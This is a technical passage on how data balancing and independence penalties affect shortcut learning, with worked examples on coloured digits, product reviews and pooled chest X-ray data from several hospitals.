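The proof works out the probability of a label given the whole image in the balanced data. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to

Σ_z P(R,C|Y,z) P(z) P(Y).

The two conditions split P(R,C|Y,z) into P(R|z) P(C|Y), so the sum becomes

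P(C|Y) P(Y) × Σ_z P(R|z) P(z) = P(C|Y) P(Y) × P(R).

P(R) is the same for both labels, so it cancels out and leaves only the strokes. C is therefore a sufficient statistic, and Proposition 4.2 applies.

The same calculation shows why the original data produces a shortcut. Without balancing, the sum contains P(z|Y) in place of P(z), so the sum differs between the labels and no longer cancels. Red noise multiplies the odds of a low digit by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. Suppose the strokes of a smudged digit favour "high" by 3 to 1 and the noise is red. The ideal classifier for the original data favours "low" by about 3 to 1, while the one for the balanced data still favours "high" by 3 to 1.

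Schrouff and colleagues expect the conditions to hold in general for anti-causal tasks in which label and attribute are linked only through a common cause. Most causal tasks violate the second condition. The coloured digits also fail to meet the conditions if the colour of the noise depends on label and attribute together, or if the images contain a second cue that is correlated with the label.

When C ⊥ Z | Y holds in the original data, a classifier that uses only the core signal satisfies all three fairness criteria on the balanced data: demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. When the label and attribute are dependent again, only equalized odds is guaranteed to hold. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes then violates demographic parity, as in the cows and camels example.

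These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If every label were correct and could always be determined from the strokes, the ideal classifier would make no mistakes in any cell, so its risk would be zero in every mixture. This would hold even if the noise carried an entangled signal or one colour appeared mostly on untidy handwriting. A violated condition is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that balancing will fail.

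The guarantee also covers only shifts in the link between label and attribute. If the noise turned green, or people began to write their sevens differently, the images within the cells would change and neither result would apply. The results also wouldn't apply if high digits became more common, since a classifier that makes more mistakes on high digits would then make more mistakes overall.

### The earlier result for a single causal graph

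Proposition 4.2 extends a result that Makar and colleagues proved for one causal graph, which also fits the coloured digits. In this graph, the label and the attribute are correlated, but neither causes the other. Both affect the image, but the label does so only through a core signal that a classifier can recover from the image. Once the label and the attribute are independent, the core signal contains all the information in the image about the label, so the ideal classifier uses only that signal. Schrouff and colleagues replaced the graph with two independence conditions, which can also be checked for other graphs.

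Makar and colleagues also bound how much the risk can rise when a network is not ideal. If the maximum mean discrepancy between the network's features for the two attribute values is at most τ in the balanced data, the risk in any other mixture exceeds the risk in the balanced data by less than 2τ. The bound holds if the features determine the label and the discrepancy covers a rich enough class of functions.

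Their experiments support the theory for balanced data but show how much harder it is to get there by weighting. In one, they pasted photographs of gulls and warblers onto water and land backgrounds. When bird and background were unrelated in training, all the methods they compared stayed robust as the link changed at test time. In another, networks had to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the attribute. The researchers removed many women without pneumonia from the training data, so that 90% of the remaining women had the disease and 90% of the men did not. The scores below give the probability that a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5:

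| Training | Tested in the training proportions | Tested with sex and disease unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Joint balancing weights | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Weights and independence penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Weighting helped, but a fall from 0.86 to 0.69 is a long way from invariance. Makar and colleagues point out that weighting alone removes the shortcut only in the limit of unlimited data and gives unstable results before that. The weights in this experiment show why. With pneumonia in 30% of the X-rays, women must make up a quarter of the patients. Each healthy woman then gets a weight of 7 and each woman with pneumonia a weight of 1/3, so much of what the network learns about healthy women rests on the 2.5% of X-rays that show them. The penalty reduced the problem. (The unweighted network did worse even in the training proportions, but its scores varied widely between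 the five runs.)

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) applies the same set-up to biographies, where the label is a person's occupation and the shortcut is gender, visible in names and pronouns. It aims for the same kind of classifier, but uses a language model to rewrite the names and pronouns instead of balancing the training data.

### Simple balancing against elaborate methods

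Balancing also did well on benchmarks that nobody had designed to meet the two conditions. Idrissi and colleagues compared it with two more complicated methods that were popular in 2021. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains a second one on data in which the first one's mistakes appear many times. It doesn't need the attribute during training. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, does need it, and keeps shifting weight towards the cells with the highest loss. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, are averages over Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI:

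| Method | Uses the attribute in training | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | no | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 74.1 |
| Cell upsampling | yes | 78.4 |
| Cell subsampling | yes | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0% and the better of the two balancing methods reached 69.6%. On the other three datasets, cell subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO averaged 81.3%. Subsampling was also much faster, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through its smaller training set, compared with 39 minutes for group DRO.

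MultiNLI differs from the others because only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words that act as the shortcut, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Cutting all six cells to the size of the smallest (1,521 pairs) keeps less than 5% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this loss cancels the benefit of balancing, and conclude that simple balancing may work only where the spurious dependence affects most of the data. They also ask whether benchmarks that such simple methods can handle represent a real problem.

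Recent comparisons look similar. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) still describes simple balancing as competitive with more complex methods. A table in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives group DRO a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on data with equally sized cells, reaches 92.9% and 88.3%. Most of these figures come from different papers with different training set-ups, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

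Deep feature reweighting is a form of balancing, and so are some newer related methods, even though they don't use the attribute to retrain the network. Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer didn't help when the cells were as uneven in the new data as in the original training set, but helped a lot when they were more even. One method they examined, automatic feature reweighting, gives more weight to examples on which the first network did badly. Many of these come from the rare cells, so the method balances the cells without using information about which cell each example belongs to.

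Adding a second technique to balancing can still help. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) used the same division into low and high digits, but with stroke thickness (thin or thick) as the attribute. It also tested networks on chest X-rays and eye scans. The best networks combined upsampling of the rare cells with disentanglement, which divides a network's features into one part for the label and one for the attribute and penalises statistical dependence between them. The combination was more robust than upsampling alone and took about as much computing.

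Other training mixtures can work as well as equal cells, or nearly as well. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the average accuracy of an ideal linear classifier over four cells after training on each of 117,649 mixtures. Equal cells gave 92.1%, which no mixture can beat in this model because the test data also has equal cells. But a tenth of the mixtures reached at least 91.8%, and some mixtures with unequal cells match the 92.1%. For example, if the labels are evenly split and 70% of the images with each label are red, colour and label are independent, and the ideal classifier is the same as for equal cells.

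## Product reviews: balancing creates a dependence that was not there

Joint balancing worked on the coloured digits, where the label shapes the image. In product reviews, the text causes the label, because shoppers read a review and then vote on whether it helped them. Suppose a classifier has to predict those votes from the text without relying on the review's tone. The weighting that removed the shortcut from the digits creates a dependence between the tone and the features that make a review helpful.

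### Eight hundred reviews

Suppose a shop has 400 reviews of books and 400 of clothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the book reviews are warm in tone and all the clothing reviews are cool. Half of each are detailed and half are vague. Detail is the core signal C, tone is the attribute Z, and the two are unrelated. Readers reward detail, and people who buy books are also more generous with their votes. Detailed book reviews always count as helpful, vague clothing reviews never do, and the other two kinds do half the time. With C=1 for detailed and Z=1 for warm,

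P(Y=1|C,Z) = (C + Z)/2.

Tone has no effect on the votes. It only indicates the product type, which causes both warm reviews and generous votes.

Counted by label and tone, these reviews give the same table as the cows and camels, with cells of 300, 100, 100 and 300. The balancing weights are therefore the same too:

| | Detailed | Vague | Weight | Detailed, weighted | Vague, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
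| Helpful, warm | 200 | 100 | 2/3 | 133 | 67 |
| Helpful, cool | 100 | 0 | 2 | 200 | 0 |
| Unhelpful, warm | 0 | 100 | 2 | 0 | 200 |
| Unhelpful, cool | 100 | 200 | 2/3 | 67 | 133 |

Weighting removes the dependence between tone and helpfulness but creates one between tone and detail. Before weighting, half of the warm reviews and half of the cool ones were detailed. After weighting, a third of the warm reviews (133 of 400) and two thirds of the cool ones (267 of 400) are detailed.

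This happens because helpfulness is a common effect of detail and product type. A cool review that was helpful must have been detailed, since vague clothing reviews never get the votes, and a warm review that was unhelpful must have been vague. Balancing enlarges these two cells, so detailed reviews become more common in the cool half of the data and vague ones in the warm half. Both labels are still present, but a weight that depends on the label acts as a partial selection on it, and selecting on a common effect makes its causes dependent.

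Tone is still useful to the classifier after balancing. The chance of being helpful rises from 1/2 to 3/4 for cool, detailed reviews and falls from 1/2 to 1/4 for warm, vague ones. It stays at 1 for warm, detailed reviews and 0 for cool, vague ones. The best estimate from detail (C) and tone (Z) therefore changes from (C + Z)/2 to (3C + Z)/4, which halves the influence of tone. Using tone doesn't improve accuracy, because calling every detailed review helpful and every vague one unhelpful is already right 83% of the time, the highest accuracy possible even with tone. But training minimises the loss, and using tone as well as detail lowers the mean squared error from 0.139 to 0.125.

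The change in the estimates follows a simple rule. For reviews with tone Z, the weights multiply the odds of "helpful" by

[P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] ÷ [P(Y=1|Z) / P(Y=0|Z)],

which is 1/3 for warm reviews and 3 for cool ones. The odds for a detailed cool review therefore go from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1. In the digit data, colour shifted the odds by the same factor whatever the pen strokes looked like, and the weights cancelled it exactly. Here the weights correct for the average effect of tone, and that average does not fit detailed reviews or vague ones.

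### Where the new dependence comes from

The balanced distribution is Q(C,Y,Z) = P(C|Y,Z) P(Y) P(Z). Adding up over the labels and dividing by P(Z) gives the share of detailed reviews for each tone:

Q(C|Z) = Σ_y P(C|Z,y) P(y).

The corresponding formula for the original data is

P(C|Z) = Σ_y P(C|Z,y) P(y|Z).

Balancing replaces P(y|Z) with P(y) and changes nothing else in the sum. Among warm reviews, two thirds of the helpful ones and none of the unhelpful ones are detailed, so the original sum is 2/3 × 3/4 + 0 × 1/4 = 1/2 and the balanced sum is 2/3 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/3. Among cool reviews, all of the helpful ones and one third of the unhelpful ones are detailed, so the original sum is 1 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 and the balanced sum is 1 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. In the original data, warm reviews are more often helpful, but they are less often detailed than cool reviews of the same helpfulness,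 and these two differences cancel. Balancing removes only the first difference, so detail now depends on tone.

The balanced sum does not depend on Z if detail and tone are independent among reviews with the same label, because P(C|Z,y) then equals P(C|y). The corresponding condition holds for the cows and camels, so joint balancing is safe there even though their table is identical to the one for reviews.

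Balancing can also work for reviews if the link between tone and votes arose differently. Suppose a shop has 1,200 reviews in which tone is unrelated to everything else, with 300 reviews for each combination of tone and label. A moderator then deletes two thirds of the warm unhelpful reviews and two thirds of the cool helpful ones, which leaves the same counts as before, 300, 100, 100 and 300. The deletions depended only on label and tone, so they didn't change how detailed the reviews in each cell are, and the weights of 2/3 and 2 restore the original proportions. Balancing therefore repairs this dataset, although it distorts the earlier one, and the table of counts is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

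### Balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

It is tempting to think of balancing as surgery on the causal graph. The product type influences both tone and votes, so making tone and votes independent would seem to cut the product type out of the graph and leave everything else alone. Schrouff and colleagues show that this picture is wrong in general. Every causal graph implies that the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable, namely its distribution given its direct causes. A distribution of this form "factorises according to" the graph. Proposition 5.1 reads:

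Suppose the graph G contains an undesired path between Z and Y, and G⁰ is G without that path. The distribution Q obtained by joint balancing need not factorise according to G⁰.

For the reviews, G⁰ has an arrow from detail to votes and no arrows to or from tone. Detail and tone would therefore be independent in any data generated by that graph, but they are dependent in the balanced reviews, which proves the proposition. The proposition is worded "need not" because the surgical picture is correct for the coloured digits.

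Schrouff and colleagues also prove the proposition with graphs in which the attribute influences the text. Veitch and colleagues describe such a case, in which an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. If this is the only link between tone and votes, tone adds nothing once the detail is known. Now suppose that a detailed review has odds of 4 to 1 of being helpful, and that the counts by label and tone are again 300, 100, 100 and 300. After balancing, the odds are 12 to 1 if the review is cool and 4 to 3 if it is warm. A classifier that had no reason to look at tone, apart from the detail that comes with it, now has one. (The paper's appendix gives an anti-causal example as well, but there the balanced data does factorise according to the reduced graph, so that example doesn't support the proposition.)

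A short simulation in the same appendix shows the effect on random data. It generates a core signal, an attribute and a label, with a hidden variable that influences both the attribute and the label, then resamples the data with the usual weights. After resampling, a statistical test finds no sign of a link between label and attribute (p = 0.34), but clear evidence of one between core signal and attribute (p < 0.0001). The p-values show that the new link exists but do not measure its strength.

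### The Amazon experiment

To test joint balancing on real text, Schrouff and colleagues used Amazon reviews of clothing, with a label for whether readers had voted a review helpful. They created the spurious dependence by using a hidden random variable both to flip some labels and to largely determine a binary attribute, which gave the label and the attribute a correlation of 0.35. To make the attribute visible in the text, they added one of two suffixes to the words "and", "the", "you", "my" and "they", so that "the" became "thexxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyy" in others. Readers had voted before the suffixes were added, so the suffixes cannot have influenced their votes.

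The labels were very uneven, so the baseline was BERT trained on label-balanced data. A second model trained on jointly balanced data. Each faced a test set with the same proportions as its own training data and another in which suffix and label were unrelated:

| | Label balancing | Joint balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in its own training proportions | 0.658 | 0.574 |
| Accuracy with the link absent | 0.558 | 0.583 |
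| Worst-group accuracy with the link absent | 0.092 | 0.399 |
| Equalized odds gap with the link absent | 0.542 | 0.060 |
| Accuracy of reading the suffix from the model's features | 0.690 | 0.545 |

The label-balanced model relied heavily on the suffix. In its worst cell it was wrong nine times out of ten, far worse than chance. Joint balancing removed most of that reliance and cut the equalized odds gap by almost 90%. But the jointly balanced model still got most of the examples in one cell wrong, with a worst-group accuracy of 0.399. Since its predictions hardly differed between the suffixes, it probably favoured one label.

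Schrouff and colleagues read too much into the fall from 0.658 to 0.574 when they describe it as a large loss in performance, because the two figures come from different test distributions. The suffix helps to predict the label in the first distribution but not in the second, so any model that uses it will score higher on the first. If the correlation of 0.35 also holds in the label-balanced data, and both suffixes are equally common there, a program that reads only the suffix would be right about 67.5% of the time, which is more often than the trained model. On the test set used for both models, the jointly balanced model scored slightly higher, by a margin not much larger than the variation between training runs.

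As with the digits, the similar scores of 0.574 and 0.583 are only weak evidence of risk invariance. In the 800 reviews, even a classifier that uses only detail is not risk-invariant in the sense used so far, since its accuracy is 75% in the original proportions and 83% in the balanced ones. Risk invariance assumes that the contents of each cell stay fixed while the cells grow or shrink, which poorly describes a shop whose mix of products or reviewers changes. If clothing reviewers began to write warmly, the helpful warm cell would contain a different mix of detailed and vague reviews.

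Another experiment by Schrouff and colleagues gives stronger evidence of lost accuracy. It compared models trained on the original data with models trained on the balanced data, across the same series of test sets. The experiment also used an independence penalty, and the choice of penalty depends on the causal graph, much as the effect of balancing does.

### Which penalty suits which graph

Veitch and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually invariant if its predictions stay the same when only the attribute changes. Nobody can check this directly in ordinary data, because each review exists in only one version, so the penalties enforce an independence that it implies. Selection adds a third case to the two described earlier:

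| Origin of the link | Required independence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Prediction and attribute, within each label | Conditional |
| The text causes the label, and label and attribute have a common cause | Prediction and attribute, overall | Marginal |
| The text causes the label, and the data was selected by label and attribute | Prediction and attribute, within each label | Conditional |

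The last row also assumes that the core signal and the attribute together contain everything the text can reveal about the label.

The 800 reviews belong in the middle row, as the counts confirm. Half of the warm reviews and half of the cool ones are detailed, so a classifier that relies only on detail passes the marginal test. It fails the conditional test because, among helpful reviews, two thirds of the warm ones and all of the cool ones are detailed. A conditional penalty would therefore penalize the classifier for using the right feature. With the moderator's deletions, the marginal penalty would do this instead, and the conditional penalty is harmless.

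Veitch and colleagues tested this advice by training BERT on Amazon clothing reviews with each kind of penalty at various strengths. In their causal task, the label was whether a review's helpful votes exceeded a threshold, and the attribute was sentiment, measured by the star rating. They controlled the link between the two by setting different thresholds for positive and negative reviews. Label and sentiment agreed in 30% of the training reviews. On a test set where they agreed in 80% of reviews, the model trained without a penalty did worse than chance. The marginal penalty gave the most robust accuracy across the test sets, but somewhat lower accuracy when the test proportions matched those in training.

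Another task on the same reviews was anti-causal: the model had to predict whether the product carried the category tag "Clothing". The conditional penalty gave the best robustness. The marginal penalty, which does not suit an anti-causal task, made the model more sensitive to swapping positive adjectives for negative ones than it was with no penalty. In another anti-causal test, where common words carried an artificial signal, changing that signal altered 1.4% of the predicted labels under the conditional penalty. Under the marginal penalty, the figure was 2.8% at best, with a loss of accuracy. On MultiNLI, where negation words are a spurious cue to the label, the conditional penalty substantially raised worst-group accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve it. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every sentence pair the same label, so its worst-group accuracy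 was zero.

For causal tasks with a common cause, the theory predicts good performance in other settings only under the further assumption that the core signal and the common cause contribute additively to the label. The 800 reviews satisfy this assumption because detail raises the chance of being helpful by one half for both books and clothing. If readers cared about detail only in book reviews, the value of detail would depend on the mix of products, and what the classifier learned in one shop might not hold in another.

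### A penalty on balanced data

Makar and colleagues got their most robust network on the chest X-rays described earlier by applying the balancing weights and then a marginal penalty. On product reviews, the same combination can undo the benefits of both the weights and the penalty.

The table below gives the ideal predictions of the chance that each of the 800 reviews is helpful, under four ways of training. We assume unlimited data, squared-error loss, a full-strength penalty, and a classifier that gives all reviews of the same kind the same score. The last column gives the mean squared error in a new shop where tone is unrelated to product type and nothing else has changed.

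| Training | Detailed, warm | Detailed, cool | Vague, warm | Vague, cool | Error in the new shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Balanced data | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.219 |
| Original data, marginal penalty | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.188 |
| Balanced data, marginal penalty | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.250 |

Balancing alone is better than doing nothing, and the penalty alone is better still, but combining them produces a classifier that has learned nothing about helpfulness. In the balanced data, cool reviews are detailed twice as often as warm ones. A classifier that scores detailed reviews higher will therefore give cool reviews higher scores on average, and the penalty counts this as dependence on tone. The classifier can avoid the penalty by giving every review the same score, or by scoring reviews on whether detail and tone match, which doesn't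 predict helpfulness. A weaker penalty would leave some of the signal intact, and a real network could satisfy the penalty while keeping more of the signal by exploiting random variation between texts. In either case, the penalty still discourages the classifier from using detail, which is the feature it should use.

Switching to the conditional penalty wouldn't help. Balancing doesn't change the mix of reviews within each cell, so among helpful reviews, the cool ones are still more often detailed than the warm ones. The core signal passes one of the two tests before balancing and neither afterwards. Veitch and colleagues call this kind of problem the main limitation of their method, which requires the core signal to be independent of the attribute in the observed data. Otherwise, the penalty discards more information than it should. They were considering natural common causes, but balancing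 can also violate this requirement.

Schrouff and colleagues observed the conflict in their Amazon data when they added a marginal penalty of varying strength and measured accuracy as the link between suffix and label changed. For models trained on the original data, medium and high strengths flattened the accuracy curve, as the theory predicts. For models trained on jointly balanced data, medium strengths made accuracy depend more on the link. The balanced models were also less accurate across the test sets than the original-data models with a similar penalty. Both kinds of model were tested on the same sets, so this comparison avoids the problem with 0.658 and 0.574.

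The experiment fits the theory but still doesn't isolate the cause of the lost accuracy. Schrouff and colleagues mostly balanced their datasets by subsampling, so the balanced models may have had fewer reviews to learn from, which could explain some of the loss. The dependence that balancing creates is also limited by how strongly the core signal determines the label, and in these reviews the text was a weak guide to the votes. For tasks with this causal graph, the researchers recommend using the penalty without balancing the data first.

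### Penalties that suppress useful signal

Choosing the matching penalty and skipping the balancing doesn't guarantee a good classifier either. Fawkes and Evans (2023) point out in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that a counterfactually invariant classifier must satisfy the independence conditions, but a classifier that satisfies them may be far from invariant. For example, suppose a program labels a review helpful when it is either detailed and warm or vague and cool. In the original 800 reviews, it labels half of the warm reviews and half of the cool ones helpful, so its marginal penalty is zero. Yet changing the tone of any review reverses its label. Training would avoid this program because it is right only half the time, but Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often such reversals occur. In the experiments by Veitch and colleagues, a lower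 penalty did go with steadier predictions, but that result can't be assumed to carry over to other models and datasets.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, studied methods, such as penalties, that force a network's features to be independent of a sensitive attribute. They call a method effective if it removes attribute information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if the features retain everything in the input that helps to predict the label at test time. Ordinary training keeps attribute information only if it helps to predict the label in the training data. When the test data come from the same distribution, that information helps there too, so no method can be both effective and harmless.

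Researchers commonly evaluate such methods on a random split of one dataset, where the theorem rules out any benefit to accuracy. Jones and colleagues confirmed this result with medical images, using eleven combinations of dataset and attribute and 660 training runs. With matching training and test data, the constraint lowered accuracy or left it about the same. They then added biases to the training data and tested on data without them. The constraint helped the disadvantaged group only when the bias affected how the disease looked in that group's images and the attribute was easy to read from the image. It helped little when the bias affected how common the disease was or how the images were labelled. When the attribute was hard to read, accuracy fell substantially for both groups, perhaps because the network could not remove the faint traces of the attribute without also removing signs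 of disease. The main experiments used a marginal constraint, although the disease causes the image in these tasks and Veitch and colleagues' advice would favour a conditional one.

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, found a similar problem with a different family of penalties, which shrink the weights a model gives to its features. Their models combined features known to cause the label with others of unknown status, some useful and some shortcuts. The penalties worked on synthetic data when the shortcut was correlated only with the known causes. When it was also correlated with useful features of unknown status, most of the penalties failed and some increased the model's reliance on the shortcut. The exception was a penalty based on accurate estimates of each feature's causal effect, which practitioners rarely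 have. On MultiNLI, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on the shortcut also harmed the model's predictions. These aren't independence penalties, and Hong and colleagues didn't study balanced data. But balancing the reviews also makes a shortcut correlated with a useful feature, which is the situation that caused the failures.

Jones and Glocker (2025) argue in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that causal knowledge is needed for any training set, because one can always construct opposing causal models that fit the data equally well but call for different remedies. They call this the "no fair lunch" problem.

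The choice of penalty matters for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a marginal penalty to stop a reward model from favouring long answers. The method sorts answers into bins by length and adds up the MMD between the scores in every pair of bins. People judge an answer after reading it, so this is a causal task like the reviews, and a marginal penalty is the right choice if quality and length are unrelated overall. If good answers tend to be longer because they explain more, the penalty will also reduce the reward for explaining.

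## Chest X-rays pooled from two hospitals

In a chest X-ray, the disease shapes the image, so joint balancing should be safer here than it was for product reviews. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested joint balancing in a common situation, where a team has X-rays from one hospital and wants to know whether adding X-rays from a second will make its classifier more reliable. Adding them often made the classifier less reliable, and balancing recovered much of the lost reliability but not all of it.

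The data came from four public collections: MIMIC (243,000 images), CheXpert (192,000), NIH (113,000) and PadChest (100,000). Each collection counts as one hospital. The nine yes-or-no labels were seven diseases, "any of these diseases" and "no finding". For each label, the researchers trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network pretrained on everyday photographs, on each hospital alone and on each pair of hospitals. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

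There were 108 comparisons, one for each combination of four starting hospitals, three hospitals that could be added and nine labels. In each comparison, both networks were tested on the same held-out images from both hospitals. Patients were divided into four groups by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and each network's score was its accuracy in the group where it did worst.

Adding a second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though that hospital was always one of the two in the test, which should favour pooling. When the researchers cut the pooled data to the size of the original hospital's data, the figure rose to 51%, so some of the benefit of pooling came from having more images.

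Worst-group accuracy was low throughout. The median was 0.36 for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and 0.16 for pneumonia, so a typical pneumonia classifier misclassified about 84% of the images in its worst group. Readers can miss this if they look only at average accuracy, which Compton and colleagues note was higher in Zech and colleagues (2018) after pooling data from two hospitals.

### How pooling links the disease to the hospital

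Within a single hospital's data, the hospital is the same for every image and cannot help to predict anything. Pooling turns it into an attribute with two values, and if the disease rates differ, this attribute predicts the label. Edema, or fluid in the lungs, appears in 26% of the CheXpert images and 2% of the NIH images. Pooled, the two collections look roughly like this:

| | Edema | No edema | Total |
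|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 49,900 | 142,100 | 192,000 |
| NIH | 2,400 | 110,600 | 113,000 |

CheXpert supplies 95% of the images with edema but only 56% of those without it. The odds of edema are about 16 times as high for a CheXpert image as for an NIH image, so a network can reduce its loss by recognising where an image comes from.

Networks can easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Compton and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of their disease networks, and it identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals that the network had not been trained on. The same features predicted the disease with only 70 to 80% accuracy. Another network, given only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each X-ray, distinguished MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest 99.6% of the time and picked the right one of the four 73% of the time.

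A network can encode which hospital an X-ray came from without using that information to predict disease, so the researchers looked for evidence of use in its accuracy on different groups of patients. Suppose hospital A has the higher disease rate. A network could then use a shortcut, predicting that patients from A are ill and patients from B are healthy. This is right for ill patients at A and healthy patients at B, and wrong for everyone else. A network that adopts the shortcut should become more accurate on those two groups and less accurate on the rest, whereas learning more about the disease itself should not lower accuracy on any group. Of the 47 settings in which worst-group accuracy fell, 37 showed the pattern expected from the shortcut.

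This is good evidence of a shortcut, though part of the pattern comes from how the 47 settings were selected. In 44 of them, the worst cell after pooling was one where the shortcut leads to the wrong label, so it is unsurprising that accuracy fell there. The simultaneous rise in accuracy among the other patients is stronger evidence.

Pooling also tended to do more harm when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. Predictions from a linear model that used only the disease and the ratio of the two rates correlated at 0.57 with the actual changes. But adding a hospital almost always improved classification of cardiomegaly, even though its rate ranges from 2.5% of images in NIH to 17% in MIMIC. Classification of pneumonia often got worse. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies less on the hospital when the disease is easier to see.

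### What balancing the disease rates achieved

To remove the link between hospital and disease, the researchers kept every image from the hospital with the higher disease rate and randomly discarded images of healthy patients from the other until the rates matched. This is joint balancing by subsampling, although the four combinations of hospital and disease status do not end up equal in size.

Balancing can discard most of a dataset. Raising the edema rate in NIH from 2% to CheXpert's 26% means keeping all 2,400 images with edema but only about 6,800 of the 110,600 without it, which removes about 92% of the NIH images.

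Compton and colleagues compared the balanced pool with both the unbalanced pool and the single hospital. The last row below combines their counts with the shares they give for each added hospital:

| | Pooling had hurt | Pooling had helped | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47 | 61 | 108 |
| Balanced pool better than unbalanced pool | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Balanced pool worse than unbalanced pool | 2 | 26 | 28 |
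| Single hospital better than balanced pool | 14 | 7 | 21 |

Balancing improved results in nearly all of the 47 settings where pooling had hurt, but in 14 of them, training on one hospital's data alone still worked better. Where pooling had already helped, balancing improved results only about half the time. Overall, the number of settings in which one hospital's data alone worked better fell from 47 to 21.

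The contrast between 45 of 47 and 35 of 61 probably overstates how well balancing targets the damage. With only three runs per setting, some pooled networks did badly by chance and would have improved with almost any retraining, while others did well by chance and were likely to do worse when retrained.

Balancing also changed how common the disease was. In the edema example, it raises the share of images with edema from 17% of the pool to 26%, which makes a network more likely to diagnose edema. If the worst cell contains ill patients, as is likely for a rare disease, this alone could raise worst-group accuracy. Label balancing helped with blond men in CelebA for the same reason, without weakening the link between hair colour and gender. We therefore can't tell from the X-ray results how much of the improvement came from breaking the link between disease and hospital.

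Balancing helped most where the two disease rates differed most. Predictions from a linear model based on the disease and the size of that difference correlated at 0.74 with the actual effects.

### Independent overall, dependent once the image is known

Lost data is one explanation for the failures. Compton and colleagues offer another, taken from *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Balancing makes the label Y independent of the attribute Z in the data as a whole. But a classifier predicts Y from the image X, and Y and Z can still be dependent among images that look the same. In symbols, Y ⊥ Z does not imply Y ⊥ Z | X.

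Schrouff and colleagues work through a minimal example in which Y and Z are independent fair coin flips and the classifier's only input is X = (Y OR Z), which is 1 if either is 1. In a medical setting, X could indicate a pale patch on an X-ray that appears if the patient is ill (Y=1) or if the hospital's scanner produces the patch (Z=1).

| | Patch | Best prediction of illness |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, scanner leaves a patch | yes | 2/3 |
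| Ill, clean scanner | yes | 2/3 |
| Healthy, scanner leaves a patch | yes | 2/3 |
| Healthy, clean scanner | no | 0 |

All four combinations of hospital and illness are equally common. Three of them have a patch, and two of those three are ill, so the best prediction for the probability of illness is 2/3 with a patch and 0 without one. Every image from the hospital with the faulty scanner has a patch, so predictions there average 2/3. At the hospital with the clean scanner, only the ill half of the patients have a patch, so predictions average 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/3. The true rate of illness is 1/2 at both hospitals.

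Either illness or a faulty scanner can produce the patch. If an image has a patch, the patient must be ill if the scanner is clean, but is equally likely to be ill or healthy if it is faulty. Further balancing can't remove this dependence between illness and scanner, because the data is already balanced and every weight equals one. More images wouldn't help either, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data. The conditions for the coloured digits rule out entangled signals like this patch.

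A classifier trained on this balanced data can do worse than one that ignores the image and always predicts 1/2, which has a mean squared error of 1/4 whatever the link between illness and hospital. The predictions in the table have an error of 1/6 on the balanced data. But if all ill patients go to the hospital with the clean scanner and all healthy ones go to the other, every image has a patch, every prediction is 2/3, and the error rises to 5/18, or about 0.28.

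Puli and colleagues make the same point with continuous measurements. In one of their examples, the classifier receives two numbers, roughly Y + Z and Y − Z, and the second has much more random noise. Adding them cancels Z, but on balanced data the best strategy is to rely mainly on the first number, because Z acts like a bit of extra noise. If Z is later linked to Y, that number becomes misleading.

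An attribute is more dangerous when the image reveals it only partly than when the image reveals it completely. Suppose each X-ray in the patch example also carries the hospital's name. At the hospital with the clean scanner, the patch then identifies the ill patients exactly. At the other, the patch carries no information about illness, and the best prediction is 1/2. Predictions then average 1/2 at both hospitals, and the classifier never has a higher squared error than one that ignores the image. It still makes more mistakes at one hospital than at the other, so it satisfies neither equalized odds nor risk invariance.

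### Digits with an entangled colour

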